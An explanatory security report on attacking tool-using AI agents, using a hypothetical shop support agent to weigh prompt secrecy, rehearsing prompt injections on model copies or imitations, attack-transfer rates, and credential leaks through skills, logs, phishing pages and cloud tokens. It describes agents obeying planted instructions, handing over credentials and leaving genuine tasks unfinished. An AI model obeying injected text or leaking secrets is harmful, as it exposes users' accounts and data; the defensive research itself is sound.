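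ToolSiphon recovered 74.3 percent of the records on average, compared with 47.0 percent for the strongest competing method. Results ranged from 59 percent for a database of marketing emails to 82 percent for medical consultations. Normal use also reveals a good deal, since 200 ordinary questions from a set of medical exams uncovered 41 percent of the medical records. The tests allowed one question per record, which is generous, and the recovered share fell when the researchers increased the collection to 700 and then 1,000 records without allowing more questions.

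ToolSiphon retrieved only information the user was already allowed to access, and it didn't retrieve the credentials the tools used. But those permissions can be very broad. Zang and colleagues found that 56.2 percent of the 4,626 tools they examined had no permissions of their own. The shop's storage tool could have the same weakness, because its token covers the whole folder of invoices no matter which customer has written in. A record may also contain a credential, such as a password Dana might type into her ticket.

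### Is it worth keeping the prompt secret?

One argument for secrecy is that an attacker who doesn't know a tool's name has to spend time probing, and the operator may notice. SecureFlag recommends showing the model only the tools and arguments it needs for each task and limiting how quickly anyone can send requests, so that defenders have more time to detect an attempt.

In Zang and colleagues' experiment, attackers who had general descriptions of the agent's other tools recovered 74.3 percent of the records, while those who had to guess the tools' functions recovered 66.3 percent. Hiding the descriptions therefore protected only about eight percent of the records, which is a rough measure of how much protection secrecy offers. Exact tool names may be more useful for hijacking an agent than for collecting data through it, but Li and colleagues' tests don't isolate the effect of knowing the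 names.

The opposing view is that a secure design must assume attackers know the prompt. OWASP advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. If an attacker can break a spending limit just by learning it, the problem is that the application relied on the model to enforce it. Attackers can also work out many rules by using the application and watching how it responds.

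OWASP extended this advice in its 2026 list of risks, published on August 4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* explains that the new category covers tool descriptions and policy information as well as system prompts. OWASP tells developers to keep credentials out of all three and not to rely on them as the only control on what a user may do.

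Zheng and colleagues likewise conclude that defenders should treat system prompts as effectively public. Their headline success rate supports this less strongly than it appears to, but the advice is still sound, because an operator can't be sure that a prompt will resist every extraction attempt, and a packaging mistake like Anthropic's can reveal an agent's design without any probing. Telling the model not to disclose its prompt is easy and may delay some attackers, but the shop's security shouldn't depend on it.

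### What an attacker would know about the support agent

Suppose an attacker opens a series of tickets with the appliance shop and extracts most of the agent's prompt from the replies. The shop has kept its tokens out of the prompt.

| What the attacker wants to know | After successful probing |
|---|---|
| Connected services | A help desk, cloud storage and email, perhaps with the providers' names |
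| Permitted actions | Reading tickets, reading files in one folder and sending email to any address |
| Argument formats | Mostly known, though the model may have invented some details |
| Approval rules | Staff must approve any email with more than one recipient |
| How the shop enforces those rules | Unknown, because the prompt doesn't contain the agent software's code |
| What each token permits | Only partly known, since a token may permit more than the tool offers |
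| Contents of the invoices | Unknown, except for anything the agent has included in a reply |
| The tokens themselves | Unknown |

The attacker can use this information to write a hostile ticket that asks for a specific folder and a single outside recipient, which avoids the approval rule even if the agent software enforces it. The information doesn't let them log in to the storage service.

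## Does a copy of the model make the original agent easier to hijack?

An attacker who knows that the support agent can read invoices and email anyone still has to find wording that its model will follow. A copy of the model lets the attacker search for that wording in private, and an exact copy works well for this. Wording found by testing on unrelated open models has mostly worked poorly when the real agent has to carry out an action. Nobody appears to have tested wording found on an imitation of the agent's model.

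### Practising out of sight

RAND's guide reports no test of its "training range" idea, but practicing on a private copy lets an attacker fail without anyone else seeing the failures or limiting how many there are. On the shop's real agent, every failed attempt leaves a strange ticket in the help desk, where an employee may read it.

Automated attacks can take so many attempts that a help desk would notice the hostile tickets. *PISmith* (2026) compares six methods, which each used between 32,000 and 194,000 queries in total to attack one small model, Meta-SecAlign-8B (2025), across 13 benchmarks.

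If the shop's agent runs on a commercial model, though, the attacker can practise more easily without a copy of the model. They can open an ordinary customer account with the same host and build a replica of the agent, using the prompt and tool descriptions that probing recovers. The replica runs on the real model, and the shop sees none of the failed attempts. The host still could, so a copy of the model mainly adds privacy from the host, along with freedom from its limits and charges.

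Rehearsing an attack on a copy is useful only if an attack that works on the copy also works on the original. Researchers call this transfer. What has to transfer depends on the kind of copy.

| Kind of copy | What it shares with the shop's model | What an attack has to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, or a downloaded open-weight model that the shop also uses | Everything in the weights | The move from a replica agent to the real one, with its own prompt, tools and filters |
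| Imitation trained on the model's answers | Similar behaviour, mostly on the kinds of question the attacker asked | The same move, plus a change of model |
| Unrelated open model | Whatever language models tend to have in common | The same move, plus a bigger change of model |

### Moving attacks from a small open model to other agents

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) measured how well attacks transfer between agents with working tools. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent handles email and files, bank payments, travel bookings or team chat. Each of the 80 task pairs combined a user's ordinary request with a hostile instruction planted in something the agent would read. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, which software verified from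 the result, such as whether a file was gone.

The transfer test used attacks built with full access to the weights of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and replayed them unchanged on seven other models. It covered only 20 of the task pairs, chosen because the attacks had already worked on Qwen3-4B. Some attacks were written for a single task and others were meant to work on many.

| Model running the agent | Released | Success of single-task attacks (%) | Success of many-task attacks (%) |
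|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (where the attacks were built) | April 2025 | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | under 2 | under 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | under 2 | under 2 |

The attacks worked much better within the Qwen family than outside it. About a quarter of them worked on Qwen3-235B, which is nearly sixty times the size of Qwen3-4B, while almost none worked on GPT-5-mini, the smaller version of GPT-5. Shared training therefore seems to matter more than size. If the shop used a large Qwen model, an attacker could usefully practise on a small one.

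These rates cover only attacks that had already worked in rehearsal. They are the right measure for an attacker who sends only those, but for many tasks that attacker would have nothing to send. Over all 80 pairs, the same method hijacked Qwen3-4B in only 23 to 24 percent of attempts.

The test also used only one source model and one style of attack, which surrounds the hostile instruction with strings of near-gibberish. Hofer and colleagues didn't test whether their more readable attacks transfer between models, so their general conclusion that attacks from small open models don't transfer to frontier models is broader than their evidence.

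### Why access to the weights helped so little

An attacker who has the weights can estimate how a small change to the hostile text would affect the probability of a particular answer. The weights-based method uses these estimates to choose token swaps that make the model more likely to start by agreeing to the attacker's request. The query-only method doesn't need the weights. One language model writes hostile messages, another scores the agent's responses, and the first rewrites the most promising messages.

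Many-task attacks from the query-only method succeeded in 45.2 percent of attempts on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1 percent for those from the weights-based method.

Part of the explanation is that agreeing to send an email is easier than sending it. To send it, the model has to name the right tool and fill in the right address, and making the model more likely to agree doesn't guarantee either. Hofer and colleagues also tried targeting the exact tool call, which worked less well, probably because a tool call is long and a single wrong character can break it.

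The calculation was also a poor guide to choosing replacement tokens. In tests in two of the workplaces, attacks succeeded about 33 percent of the time when the researchers chose tokens at random, compared with 25 percent when they used the weights. Estimates of the best next step are often wrong because small changes to a prompt have erratic effects.

Most of the successful query-only attacks were plausible prose, which a language model can write easily. Qwen3-4B often followed instructions that falsely claimed authority. GPT-5 generally ignored those, and the attacks that worked on it looked like ordinary document contents or a step the agent had to complete before it could help the user.

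However, the result depends heavily on the model that writes the attacks. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini, the many-task success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2 to 10.7 percent, less than half the rate of the weights-based method.

A copy is still useful, since its owner can run the query-only method on it as well. The benefit seems to come mostly from unlimited private attempts, with little added by being able to read the weights.

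### Do studies with stronger transfer require an action?

Several studies report much better transfer than Hofer and colleagues found, but most of them only required the target to produce certain text.

In *ObliInjection* (2025), Wang, Jia and Gong planted one hostile item among many harmless ones, such as a product review written to make a shopping site's summary call the product useless. An attack succeeded if the answer contained a keyword, and the tests involved no tool calls. Attacks built using five open models from 2024 and early 2025 succeeded 24.0 percent of the time on GPT-4o (May 2024). With four or fewer open models, the rate never exceeded 3 percent.

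The much higher figure of 95.2 percent came from an attack that also used token probabilities from GPT-4o itself, which took about 120,000 queries. The same attack then worked 87.3 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attack can therefore transfer very well to another company's model, but this one was tuned on a commercial model rather than rehearsed privately, as RAND describes.

*Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) refined attacks on a surrogate model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them on seven text tasks, such as revealing a secret word or adding a sentence to an email draft. The average success rate was 49.6 percent including the surrogate, and 44.1 percent on the other four models, all from 2024. The unrefined starting prompts, assembled from attacks written by players of an online game, averaged 41.3 percent on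 those four models. On GPT-4o-mini, both versions scored 23.2 percent. Refining the prompts on the surrogate therefore added less than three percentage points on average, and most of the transfer came from the players' original attacks.

Jailbreak tests are also text-only. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to produce material its developer trained it to refuse. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), 28 of 40 conversations developed on an open model also worked on GPT-5 by the looser of two measures, and seven worked by the stricter one. *JailBound* (2026) reports weaker transfer from Qwen2.5-14B (September 2024) to closed models, with the lowest rates for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Neither result shows how often an agent would send an email to the right outside address.

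*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) did require correct tool calls. They prepared attacks on GPT-5-nano (August 2025) and then tried them on other models in two small tests. The first test used one attacker goal across 16 banking tasks, and the second used eight pairs of user task and attacker goal from all four AgentDojo environments.

| Target | Released | Fixed goal, success (%) | Mixed tasks, success (%) |
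|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 45.0 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | April 2025 | 7.9 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 1.7 | 55.8 |

It's hard to draw a general rate from these results, since Gemini 2.5 Flash has both the lowest and the highest. They do show that attacks can sometimes transfer well to an agent with tools, even from one company's model to another's. In the 55.8 percent case, a user might notice something was wrong, because the agent completed the user's own task only 6.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without an attack.

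### A practice target has to be hard to fool

In a public competition, people tried to hijack agents built on many different models. The organisers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on other models, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Attacks that had beaten robust models worked widely, while those that had beaten weak models mostly worked only on other weak ones. Attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 12 to 69 percent of tries against other models, depending on the model. Hofer and colleagues note that 95 of the attacks that beat Qwen in this competition failed on every closed model.

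In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models and real tool calls. They trained a small language model to write hostile instructions, rewarding it whenever an agent obeyed. At first it never succeeded against the strongest targets, so it had no rewards to learn from. The researchers therefore trained it on an easier target before moving it to a harder one. After starting on GPT-4o-mini, it hijacked GPT-5.6-Luna (2026) in only 1.4 percent of test cases, with ten attempts at each. When it started on GPT-5-nano, it succeeded in 87.5 percent.

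After further training on the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra, the attacker model also succeeded against six models it had not been trained on, all from 2026. On GPT-6-Luna, it succeeded in 21.4 percent of single attempts and in 47.3 percent of cases within ten attempts, which is the strongest evidence against a general barrier to transferring attacks between models. The lowest success rate within ten attempts was 21.8 percent, on Gemini-3.6-flash. None of the targets was an Anthropic model.

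The two GPT-6-Luna figures also show how rehearsal could help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 21.4 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 91 percent of the time (1 − 0.786¹⁰ ≈ 0.91). The measured rate was about half that, so successes were concentrated in certain tasks. An attacker who could practise privately would learn which tasks those were before sending anything to the real agent.

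Yin and colleagues transferred a trained attacker that writes a new message for each situation, whereas Hofer and colleagues transferred fixed strings. That may explain much of the difference between their results, but it doesn't make a copy more valuable, because Yin and colleagues trained their attacker through public APIs and didn't need any model's weights. A stolen copy of a robust model would, however, let an attacker do the same training without the host seeing it.

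### Attacking through an imitation

*Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) describes Model Leeching, a method that Birch and colleagues proposed in 2023 for imitating a model and then trying out attacks on the imitation. Most later research has not measured whether such attacks also work on the original model. For example, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six ways to imitate a model, including Model Leeching. They measured how capable each imitation was and how closely it matched the original, but not whether attacks found on it worked on the original.

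The closest test is by Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They first measured how similarly pairs of models represent text internally. For each model, they recorded which of 10,000 harmless prompts it represents as close neighbours, then calculated:

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models ÷ neighbour pairs found in either model

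Across 20 open models, a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar.

They then deliberately raised the similarity by training one model on another's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. Qwen-2.5 7B imitated Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B imitated Qwen-2.5 7B, and Qwen-2.5 14B imitated Gemma-2 27B. All are 2024 models. In the Gemma pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator worked better on the original after this training than before it, including new jailbreaks built using the imitator's weights.

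This is good evidence that an imitation can be a better practice target than the open model it started from. It's also worrying for defenders, because the attacker never had to ask the original a suspicious question, and 52,000 requests is far fewer than the millions that Anthropic has reported. But all three originals were small open models, and the attacks only had to make them produce forbidden text. No published study appears to have used an imitation of a model to attack a tool-using agent built on the original.

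Such a test could plausibly go either way. The companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude collected tool-use answers in particular, so their imitations may make tool calls much as Claude does. But ordinary answers contain few examples of a model resisting a hostile instruction, so an imitation may not learn to resist. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) gives an example that doesn't involve agents. An automated attack produced unsafe answers from an imitation of a medical model in all 100 test cases, and the failures were much more severe than in the two models used for comparison. An attacker practising on that imitation would have learned very little about the original, because every attempt would have succeeded. If agents behave like those in the competition, attacks that work on such an easy target would also be the least likely to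 work on other models.

### Exact weights in a different agent

If an attacker has the agent's exact weights, an attack developed on the copy won't fail because of differences between the models. It can still fail because a model usually chooses its tokens partly at random. In Hofer and colleagues' transfer test, single-task attacks that had already worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts on that same model.

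Rehearsing attacks on a copy is also harder when the model is robust. The best query-only attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in under 5 percent of attempts, although the many-task version eventually worked on 30 percent of the task pairs. Someone with GPT-5's weights could search for those pairs in private.

The replica agent would have to be quite accurate. Hofer and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the agent's tools and how its software arranged the prompt. They also prepared their many-task attacks without the travel workplace. On Qwen3-4B, the query-only attacks worked nearly as well there as in the workplaces used in preparation, but on GPT-5 they never worked there. The details that an attacker can recover by probing may therefore be more useful against a robust model than a weak one.

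Some defences run outside the model, such as a host's filter on its inputs and outputs, and a thief who took only the weights wouldn't have a copy of the filter to test attacks on. Chen and colleagues reached Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) through a service that added such a filter, and they think it probably explains part of their low attack success rate of 12.6 percent.

The real agent may also behave differently from a test agent when the model is unsure. In the simulation, GPT-5 often asked a clarifying question instead of acting, which ended the attack because nobody replied. The shop's support agent would send its question to whoever opened the ticket, so an attacker who had opened it could answer.

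If the shop runs its agent on an unmodified open-weight model, it can test attacks as easily as an outsider can, and more realistically, because it can include its own prompt, tools and filters.

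## How do credentials leak from a running agent?

The agent software can copy a credential into a place where other people can read it. This often happens by accident, before any attacker is involved. The model can also give a credential away, for instance by typing a password into a fake login page. Neither kind of leak requires a copy of the model.

### Following one key through the shop's agent

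The appliance shop keeps its help-desk token in a configuration file, which the agent software reads when it starts. Developers often do this for convenience, according to *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. At this point, only the shop's administrators and programs running under the agent's account can read the token.

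Suppose the shop installs an add-on that sorts tickets by urgency. Its developer added a line that prints all the settings, including the token, to check that they had loaded, then forgot to remove the line. In an ordinary program, the printed text would go to a screen or a server log that customers never see. But agent software usually captures what a tool prints and adds it to the context window, so the token enters the model's input every time the add-on runs.

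The agent software may then save the whole conversation, including the token, in a log. Many agents also have a memory, made up of notes that the software saves from one session and loads into later ones. If the notes include the token, it could be in the context window weeks later, when a different customer writes in.

| Where the token is | How it got there | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | The shop stored it there | Administrators and programs running under the agent's account |
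| Program output | The add-on printed it | The agent software and anything else that records the output |
| Context window | The agent software added the output | The company hosting the model, and anyone who gets the model to repeat it in that conversation |
| Log | The agent software saved the conversation | Employees and suppliers with access to the logs |
| Memory | The agent software saved notes from the session | Anyone who can open the notes or get the model to repeat them later |

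An attacker who opens a ticket joins the conversation where the add-on runs, so they can ask the agent to quote the add-on's output. The model may refuse, but if it quotes the output, the attacker gets the exact token. Removing the faulty line prevents new leaks but leaves the copies in the log and memory, so the shop also has to replace the token.

Credentials can reach the context window even without a faulty add-on. MITRE's *RAG Credential Harvesting* describes how a company may load internal documents into a database that its agent searches, without noticing that some contain passwords. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* covers the same problem in email, shared files and notes that an agent can access through its tools.

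### How often do add-ons leak credentials?

Developers call many of these add-ons skills. A skill is a set of files containing instructions for the model and, often, scripts for the agent to run. The scripts usually run with the agent's permissions, so they can read its configuration files and any keys the agent software has loaded.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace. They searched the instructions and code for suspicious handling of credentials, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with Claude Code and fake credentials, marked so that any leak could be traced to the skill responsible. Each skill ran three times normally and three times with hostile instructions planted in the material it processed.

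Three researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that did something suspicious. They cleared 907 that sent credentials only where their documentation said they would. The other 520 skills, 3.1 percent of the sample, had 1,708 security issues. The researchers judged 83 of these skills malicious, including one advertised as a weather forecast tool that sent the user's credential file to an attacker.

The remaining 437 skills leaked credentials by accident and accounted for 1,371 of the issues. Debugging output and similar messages caused 1,007 of those, or 73.5 percent. One skill for Google's office software printed its access token and refresh token. Another 249 issues were keys written directly into a skill's files, and 110 were keys passed in places such as command lines, where other programs on the same computer may be able to read them.

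The 3.1 percent figure may be too low, because the code analysis couldn't follow a key that a program copied from one variable to another. The figure is also a share of all skills, including many that never handle a credential, so the rate is probably higher among skills that connect to a company's help desk or mailbox.

Chen and colleagues' claim that 89.6 percent of the affected skills leak during normal use is less convincing. By their own classification, 237 of the 520 leaked in at most one of the three normal runs. These counted as vulnerable because of the runs with hostile instructions, where a single leak was enough. A printed key is also useful only to someone who can see it. When a programmer runs a skill on their own laptop, no stranger takes part in the conversation, although the key may still reach the model's host and the log. The same skill is much more dangerous in the shop's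 support agent, which replies to anyone who opens a ticket.

Chen and colleagues recommend that agent software remove recognisable credentials from program output before it reaches the model. This would prevent many accidental leaks without requiring thousands of developers to fix their skills, but like the scanners that clean training data, it would probably miss many passwords.

### Copying the files around a model

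An agent also depends on files outside its model. According to MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration*, these can include system prompts, tool settings, skills and deployment settings. Anyone who obtains these files obtains every secret written in them. A key in a settings file is complete and usually appears beside the name of the service that accepts it, whereas a key memorised by a model may be hard to extract and mixed in with invented ones.

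Disguising the key doesn't help much. In one skill, the developer had written a secret in Base64, a standard text encoding that anyone can reverse without a password. It is better if the file contains only the name of a setting and each user supplies the value on their own computer. Someone who copies the file then learns that the skill needs a help-desk token, but doesn't get the token.

Deleting a key from a published package doesn't remove it from independent copies, which don't update when the original changes. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6 percent of the cases where a key was written into the files, but the researchers still found removed keys in more than 50 such copies. As with memorised keys, only revoking the key fully solves the problem.

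Agent software can also write secrets into a package without the developer noticing. When a Claude Code user approves a command and chooses "don't ask again", the program saves the approval in a settings file. If the command contained a password, the file may contain it too, and the developer may later publish the file with the rest of the project. Smith (2026) reports in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 public repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives a partial breakdown, with 1,122 in the local settings files and 1,160 in places such as project histories, shared settings and saved chats with the agent.

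### The exposed ClawdBot control panels

A running agent's configuration file can leak if the owner puts the agent's control panel on the internet. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) records a case from January 2026 involving ClawdBot, an open-source personal assistant now called OpenClaw. People run it on their own computers and connect it to their messaging accounts.

The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of ClawdBot control panels on the public internet. Some required no login, and a configuration mistake let him bypass the login on others. The panel displayed the agent's configuration file, which stored credentials in plain text. Across several installations, he found API keys for Anthropic's models, tokens for Telegram bots, Slack credentials, and links for connecting a new device to a Signal account.

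O'Reilly could also talk to the agent through the panel. The agent showed him its system prompt when he asked, and it ran a command that listed more secrets. In at least one installation, the agent had full administrator rights inside its container. According to MITRE, he could have used this access to copy private conversations and send messages in the owners' names.

MITRE classes the case as an exercise because O'Reilly was doing research. The case shows that strangers could access the credentials, but not how many owners had credentials stolen. In a separate report on OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) describes a broader design problem in which one agent could read every file, use credentials and send data over the network without approval between those steps.

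### When the model gives credentials away

An agent that can read its own configuration file can be tricked into sending it to an attacker. MITRE describes a 2025 demonstration in which the security company Invariant Labs hid instructions in a tool's description. The agent followed them, reading files that contained credentials and copying their contents into an argument of the tool call, which sent them to the tool's operator.

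Attackers may not need hidden instructions if the agent's job includes logging in to websites. A fake login page requires the same information as a real one, so the agent has to work out whether the page belongs to the right service. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models do this, using synthetic passwords and simulated websites for 15 fictional services.

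In the sign-in task, the user gave the agent a web address and asked it to log in. In the inbox task, the agent had all the user's account details and was asked to deal with some email, but not to log in anywhere. Half the cases in each task led to an unsafe page and half to a genuine one. A case counted as a leak if the agent submitted real account information to an unsafe page. A case with a genuine page counted as unfinished if the agent submitted no form. The figures in the table are averages over several wordings of the request and several kinds of safety guidance.

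| Model | Sign-in: leaked (%) | Sign-in: unfinished (%) | Inbox: leaked (%) | Inbox: unfinished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6 | 0.1 | 9.4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9 | 9.4 | 20.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7 | 12.8 | 41.4 | 45.3 |

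Every model leaked in both tasks. After logging in to an unsafe page, agents also tended to fill in a second page that asked for identity or financial details.

Some of these leaks are less serious because the page is genuine. In one eighth of the unsafe cases, the page had the correct address but an unencrypted connection, so someone spying on the network could read a password sent to it. The models missed this problem far more often than most others, with leak rates of 81 to 94 percent in the sign-in task. Leaving these cases out would lower Sonnet 5's rate from 19.9 to about 10 percent and Opus 4.8's from 31.2 to about 23 percent.

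The unfinished rates for the inbox task are also hard to interpret. The user never asked the agent to log in, so ignoring an emailed request for a password could be the right decision even when the email is genuine. Because the services were fictional, the models couldn't recognise their addresses as they might a well-known bank's, so leak rates for real services could be quite different.

### Checking the address or just being careful

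Some of the sign-in tests gave the agent the service's official address and told it to compare this with the page's address before entering a password. This made five of the seven models safer and more useful than with no guidance. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9 to 22.4 percent, and the share of genuine sign-ins it left unfinished fell from 25.0 to 1.6 percent. An agent that knows the official address can recognise genuine pages as well as fake ones, so it has less reason to abandon a genuine sign-in.

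With guidance, the other two models also leaked less but didn't complete more genuine sign-ins. Gemini 3.6 Flash had already completed all of them without it. Llama-3.1-8B's leak rate fell only from 83.9 to 71.9 percent, while its unfinished rate rose from 5.2 to 15.6 percent.

General advice to act safely had much less effect. GPT-5-mini still leaked in 70.3 percent of cases, and Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more often than with no guidance. However, those tests didn't supply the official address, so the better results from checking may be due as much to the extra information as to the instruction.

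Ahmed and colleagues also varied how the user worded the request. When the user expressed doubt about the address and asked the agent to check it first, GPT-5-mini's leak rate in the sign-in task was 9.4 percent, compared with 59.9 percent for a neutral request. But it left 46.9 percent of genuine sign-ins unfinished, compared with none for the neutral request. In the inbox task, the five commercial models had leak rates of at most 3.1 percent with the cautious wording, but they completed at most 4.2 percent of the genuine cases. Part of the reason may be that half of these tests didn't include the official address, so the agent couldn't reliably check.

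Agents were also poor at finding a safe way to finish the job. In a third set of tests, the email contained a fake link, but the user did need to log in, and the correct address was available in the agent's records or an earlier email. GPT-5-mini did best, logging in at the right address without leaking anything in 27.7 percent of cases. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing in these tests but also never logged in.

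Even with the official address, most models leaked credentials in 12 to 55 percent of sign-in cases, partly because comparing names doesn't catch a page that has the right name but an unencrypted connection. Ordinary software can check both every time, so a credential vault could do this before releasing a password, without relying on the model's judgement.

A model may also disclose credentials that nobody asked for. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) told an OpenClaw agent to fill in the enquiry form on a website they had made for an imaginary pie business. The form asked for an email address and other routine customer details. The agent put its email addresses, passwords, API keys and GitHub tokens in the email field. It ran on a small model designed to work without the usual safety restrictions, and Kirk and Daly give no success rate, so the example shows only that such a leak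 can happen. They work for Okta, which sells software for managing agents' access and advertises it in the same article.

### Which of these leaks need a copy of the model?

None of these leaks requires an extracted model, and several don't involve the model at all. Probing an extracted copy helps mostly when the attacker has to get the agent to do something.

| Leak | Does it require an extracted model? | Does probing make it easier? |
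|---|---|---|
| Key in a published skill or settings file | No | No, the attacker can read the file |
| Key in a log or memory file that the attacker can open | No | No |
| Key on an exposed control panel | No | No, though questioning the agent may reveal more keys |
| Key in the context window | No | Yes, the attacker obtains it by questioning the agent |
| Hijacked agent sends its own credential files | No, but an attacker could rehearse on a copy | Yes, it can reveal which tools the agent has |
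| Agent enters a password on a fake login page | No, but an attacker could test pages on a copy | Yes, it can reveal which services the agent uses |

A copy of an agent's model could help somewhat in designing a fake login page, because models differ in which signs of fraud they miss. In the sign-in task, Opus 4.8 entered account details on 34.4 percent of pages whose address was just a string of numbers, while Sonnet 5 did so on 6.2 percent. An attacker who knew which model the agent used could therefore test several versions of a page on a copy or, for a commercial model, through an ordinary customer account.

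## How far can an attacker get with one agent's credential?

An attacker who steals a credential can do anything it permits, and the default identity a cloud platform assigns to an agent can permit far more than the agent's job requires. In a test on Google's cloud, one agent's token gave researchers access to all the stored files in a customer's project. Intruders have also used stolen tokens to get into many companies' systems, but none of the three recent incidents described below began with an extracted model.

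### How a running agent gets its identity

Suppose the appliance shop moves its support agent to a cloud platform that runs agents for customers. The agent still has to prove its identity to the storage service. The shop could save a permanent key in a file, but someone might copy the file, and the key might work for years. Cloud platforms usually offer a safer arrangement:

1. When the shop deploys the agent, the platform attaches a service account to the virtual machine or container where the agent will run.
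2. When the agent software needs a file, it asks the metadata service for a token. This is a small internal service that answers programs running in that environment.
3. The metadata service returns a temporary token for the attached service account.
4. The agent software adds the token to its request, and the storage service checks what the account may do. When the token expires, the software asks for another.

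The shop no longer has a permanent key to lose. But the metadata service can't distinguish the agent software from an add-on or from code the model just wrote, so any of them can obtain the token. The token's short life doesn't help much while an attacker's code is still running there, because the code can request a new one.

AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes this arrangement for Amazon's agent platform. The arrangement is the same under every network setting, so cutting a sandbox off from the internet doesn't remove its credentials.

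### One token on Google's Vertex AI

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Double Agents*, a study of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI systems. The researchers built an agent and deployed it in their own project, where it ran under a default service account that Google creates and manages. The agent had a tool that requested the account's token from the metadata service and returned it in the agent's answer. The researchers then used the token to test what it gave them access to.

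| What the token might open | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Every storage bucket (a container for files) in the customer's project | The researchers could read all the files |
| Restricted software images that form the core of Google's agent service | They downloaded several, which ordinary customer accounts couldn't do |
| The list of other restricted images | They could see it, including images they hadn't known about |
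| Files from the agent's deployment, in a separate project that Google manages | They could read them, including the agent's packaged code |
| A restricted Google bucket named in those files | Blocked |
| The customer's Gmail, Calendar and Drive | Blocked by default |
| Changes to Google's production images | Blocked, according to Google |

The shop's agent needs to read one folder of invoices and warranty terms. With the default account, its token could also read supplier contracts, staff records and database backups, if the shop kept those in the same project. An old backup might contain a password that lets the thief into another system. The storage permissions that Unit 42 lists are read-only, so the thief couldn't use them to delete or alter the shop's files.

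The software images belong to Google, so their exposure harms a customer only indirectly. An attacker could study them for weaknesses in the service that runs everyone's agents, though the researchers don't report finding any this way. They were concerned about the format of the packaged agent code, which can run hidden commands when a program loads it. Someone able to replace the packaged code might gain lasting control of the agent, but the researchers didn't test this.

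The researchers deployed the malicious agent themselves, so the study is good evidence of what an attacker could access with a stolen token, but only weak evidence of how easily an outsider could steal one. An outsider would first have to get code running in the shop's agent. Unit 42 suggests that attackers could disguise malicious agents as useful ones and share them online. A malicious skill, like those Chen and colleagues found on a public marketplace, could also request the token, as could code written by a hijacked model. The study didn't test any of these routes.

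Google responded by revising its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and how. It also recommended that customers replace the default account with one of their own, whose permissions they can restrict. The deployment process has changed since the researchers' test, and their original code may no longer work. But the researchers don't say that Google reduced the default account's permissions.

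### Why the token didn't open Gmail

On Google's cloud, a request has to pass two checks. The token's scope must include the service, and the service account must have permission for the action. A thief can therefore do only what appears on both lists:

actions open to the thief = actions within the token's scope ∩ actions the account may perform

The default scope in Unit 42's test included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers couldn't narrow it. Only the account's lack of permission kept an attacker from using the token to reach the company's mail and documents. If an administrator later gave the account access to Drive, perhaps so the agent could read one shared folder, the scope wouldn't stop an attacker from using that access too.

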